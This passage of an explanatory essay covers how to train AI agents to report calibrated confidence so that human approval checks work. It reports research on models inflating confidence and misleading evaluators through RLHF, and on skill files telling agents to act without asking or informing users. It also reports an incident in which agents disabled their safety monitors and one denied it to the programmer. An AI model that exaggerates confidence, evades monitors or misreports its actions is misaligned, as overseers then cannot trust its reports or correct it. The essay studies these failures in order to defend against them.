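or 100% if the formula gives more than that. With λ = 1, an agent that believes 70% reports 95%, and it reports 100% for every action it considers at least 75% likely to be right. The earlier example had 150 requests at 98% and 50 at 86%. All 200 would now show 100%, and the overseer couldn't tell which 50 to examine. Raising λ to 10 reduces the exaggeration to 2.5 points, but it never quite disappears while approval earns a reward.

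### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models have the same flaw as rewarding only finished tasks. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess might earn the point however unsure the model is, so admitting doubt never scores higher. If two models had the same knowledge, the one that guessed when unsure would outscore the one that admitted doubt.

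Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software. An agent that stopped because a bug report was ambiguous would score the same as one that broke the program.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected score of

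p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of three points, as in the table above. The database deletion, with its threshold of 98.75%, would need a penalty of 79. Without a stated threshold, a model can't know whether a test calls for caution or for its best guess. Kalai and colleagues want to change the main benchmarks rather than add a separate test of honesty, which would be one score against many that reward guessing.

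They identify an incentive but don't measure how much of models' overconfidence it causes. Human raters may be another cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, and that models trained to imitate those ratings learn the same preference.

Models express uncertainty more often when training rewards it. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), researchers gave Qwen3-8B as much reward for expressing uncertainty as for a right answer. It then declined to answer 55.2% of one set of factual questions, and its accuracy on those it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it declined to answer 27.5%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

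That reward carries the opposite risk, because a model could get full marks by declining every question. This model didn't go that far, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from doing so. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models. For an agent, the right size for this reward depends on how long a review takes compared with how long it takes to repair an error.

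### Training on people's approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a second model to imitate people's judgements of the first model's outputs, then use its scores as the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes errors harder to catch. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

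| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the share of the models' outputs that people approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The evaluators spent at least as long on each output as before, so they hadn't become careless. Some of the wrong answers had become more persuasive, with consistent arguments and invented evidence.

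A 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on these figures. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code for the experiments and found that it had cut the passages so short that the model being trained couldn't have worked out the answer to about 86–88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but couldn't tell whether it was right.

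Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the two question-answering rewards, with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer lost accuracy as it gained reward. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, and they still think the underlying risk is plausible. Wen and colleagues told them the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators face similar limits.

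The original percentages are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary training does. But the critique suggests that training on approval is most dangerous when the person or model giving approval can't see the evidence that would expose an error. Many approval requests are like this, because they show a command without its effects. If developers trained an agent on users' clicks, they might give it one point per approval. If users approved 97% of sound commands and, like Anthropic's testers, about 86% of dangerous ones, the agent would earn an average of 0.97 points for proposing a sound command and about 0.86 for a dangerous one.

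### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

When training tasks have known answers, developers can reward accurate confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score.

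The reward needs both terms, one for correctness and one for accurate confidence. If training rewarded only accurate confidence, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting 0% confidence. With both terms, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so a model can't increase its expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

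The logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors more heavily, doesn't work here without a change because it can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest one. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require several facts. They removed some of the passages needed to answer them, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy, in percentage points. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

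| Training | Accuracy | Calibration gap | AUROC | Gap on six unfamiliar question sets | AUROC on those sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 21 | 0.68 |

The right-or-wrong reward made the model more accurate but left its confidence useless for finding errors. RLCR made the model nearly as accurate, and its confidence reports were much better. If 10 of 200 requests contained errors, an overseer who reviewed the 50 with the lowest confidence would find about five of the errors at an AUROC of 0.69, twice as many as by picking at random.

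Instructions helped much less than the reward. Telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number narrowed its calibration gap only from 37 points to 34. But RLCR still had a large gap of 21 points on unfamiliar questions, so an agent trained on web searches could be badly overconfident when working with a database.

A separate model can sometimes judge answers better than the model that gave them. In mathematics, a classifier trained to predict which answers were right had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR. The classifier was equally well calibrated but required running a second large model.

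### Training an agent to predict how its task will end

An agent's action may look fine and still lead to failure twenty steps later. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, published in October 2026, adapts calibration training to this problem. The agent attempts the same task six times and at every step estimates its chance of succeeding. The scoring rule compares each estimate with how the attempt ended, so the agent loses reward for saying 80% at the first step of an attempt that fails.

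On household tasks in a text-based simulation, four versions of this reward reduced the calibration gap from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12. The agent still succeeded at about a fifth of its tasks. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeded. Its average stated confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that reported 6% confidence at every step would also have had almost no calibration gap.

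Discrimination improved less. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The paper warns that this figure pools steps from different tasks and attempts, so it reflects task difficulty and how close an attempt is to its end, as well as foresight about the attempt. Comparing attempts at the same task and the same step removes both effects.

These comparisons showed that the agent had mainly become better at recognising which tasks it would fail. It did not reliably improve at predicting which attempts at the same household task would fail. AUROC for these predictions was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, although at most 20 tasks had both successful and failed attempts to compare. In a second set of text games, this AUROC did improve by 0.07 over the first three steps. An overseer deciding whether to approve a particular deletion needs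 this kind of prediction about individual attempts.

Recognizing hard tasks earlier could still help a developer decide which jobs to give an agent. On household tasks, the AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The main tests used a model with 7 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter model showed a smaller gain. Nobody has shown that the method works on the much stronger agents companies now use.

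### Instruction files that tell agents not to ask

An agent trained to ask at sensible times also follows instructions it reads while working, and these may tell it not to ask. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) analysed 1.53 million English-language "skills" from public code repositories. Skills are reusable instruction files that agents load for particular kinds of task, such as publishing a software release. The study used about 2,100 hand-labelled lines and a classifier trained mostly on those labels.

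About 5.8% of the skills, or 88,000, contained at least one instruction that loosened human oversight, such as telling the agent to proceed without confirmation. Instructions that tightened oversight were more common, appearing in 16.9% of skills. Of the loosening instructions, 70.1% applied unconditionally rather than only in certain situations, such as automated tests. Skills that ran shell commands, installed software or used administrator privileges had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening instruction, compared with other skills with a similar amount of text about oversight.

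Some instructions affect what the agent reports as well as when it asks for approval. The most common type among the most widely copied loosening instructions told the agent to act without informing the user, and made up 22.6% of them.

Sanko and Tian think most of these lines are there for convenience, not as attacks. But people copy skills into situations the author never considered, where a line that saves time on a test database could remove the only check on a live one. People who adapt a skill rarely notice or change such lines, since 93.4% of edited copies left the oversight instructions as they were. Existing security scanners also miss many of them because they look for malicious content. The better of two scanners caught 46% with a language model's help, while the same language model caught 61% when asked specifically about oversight.

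The counts are probably too low, because the researchers' search phrases found only about a third of the loosening instructions in a random sample. The study also examined only what the files contain, not whether agents obey them. If an agent obeys a line telling it not to ask, the overseer never sees its confidence report, however well calibrated. Sanko and Tian distinguish checks that the surrounding software enforces from those that exist only as instructions. Software doesn't enforce an agent's habit of asking, even a trained one, so permanent deletions should also have a fixed approval rule.

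### False reports and records the agent can't edit

Training can lead an agent to exaggerate, but an agent may also make false statements about what it has done. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. One of them, running GPT-6 Astra, then denied it to the programmer, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Either way, the denial would have misled anyone who relied on it. One incident doesn't show how often agents make such statements.

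But an overseer can't tell from the wording of an approval request whether the agent's statements are true, so the facts in the request should come from records the agent can't edit, like those kept by the monitor behind the Cumulative Consent Ledger. For the deletion, the database can supply the number of records and the number of pairs without a date of birth, the backup server can supply the time of the last backup, and a protected log can list the commands the agent has run. OpenAI took a similar precaution after a long-running model failed in unexpected ways, adding monitoring of whole trajectories before it restored limited internal access (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

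Independent records of outcomes can also expose inflated confidence. For example, an agent might report 99% confidence in each of 200 actions and get ten wrong. If its true error rate were 1% and the errors were independent, the chance of at least ten errors would be about one in 25,000. But these records can't reveal a doubt that the agent left out of the current request. The overseer still needs evidence about the action itself, and somebody still needs to audit a random sample of the actions the agent was confident about.
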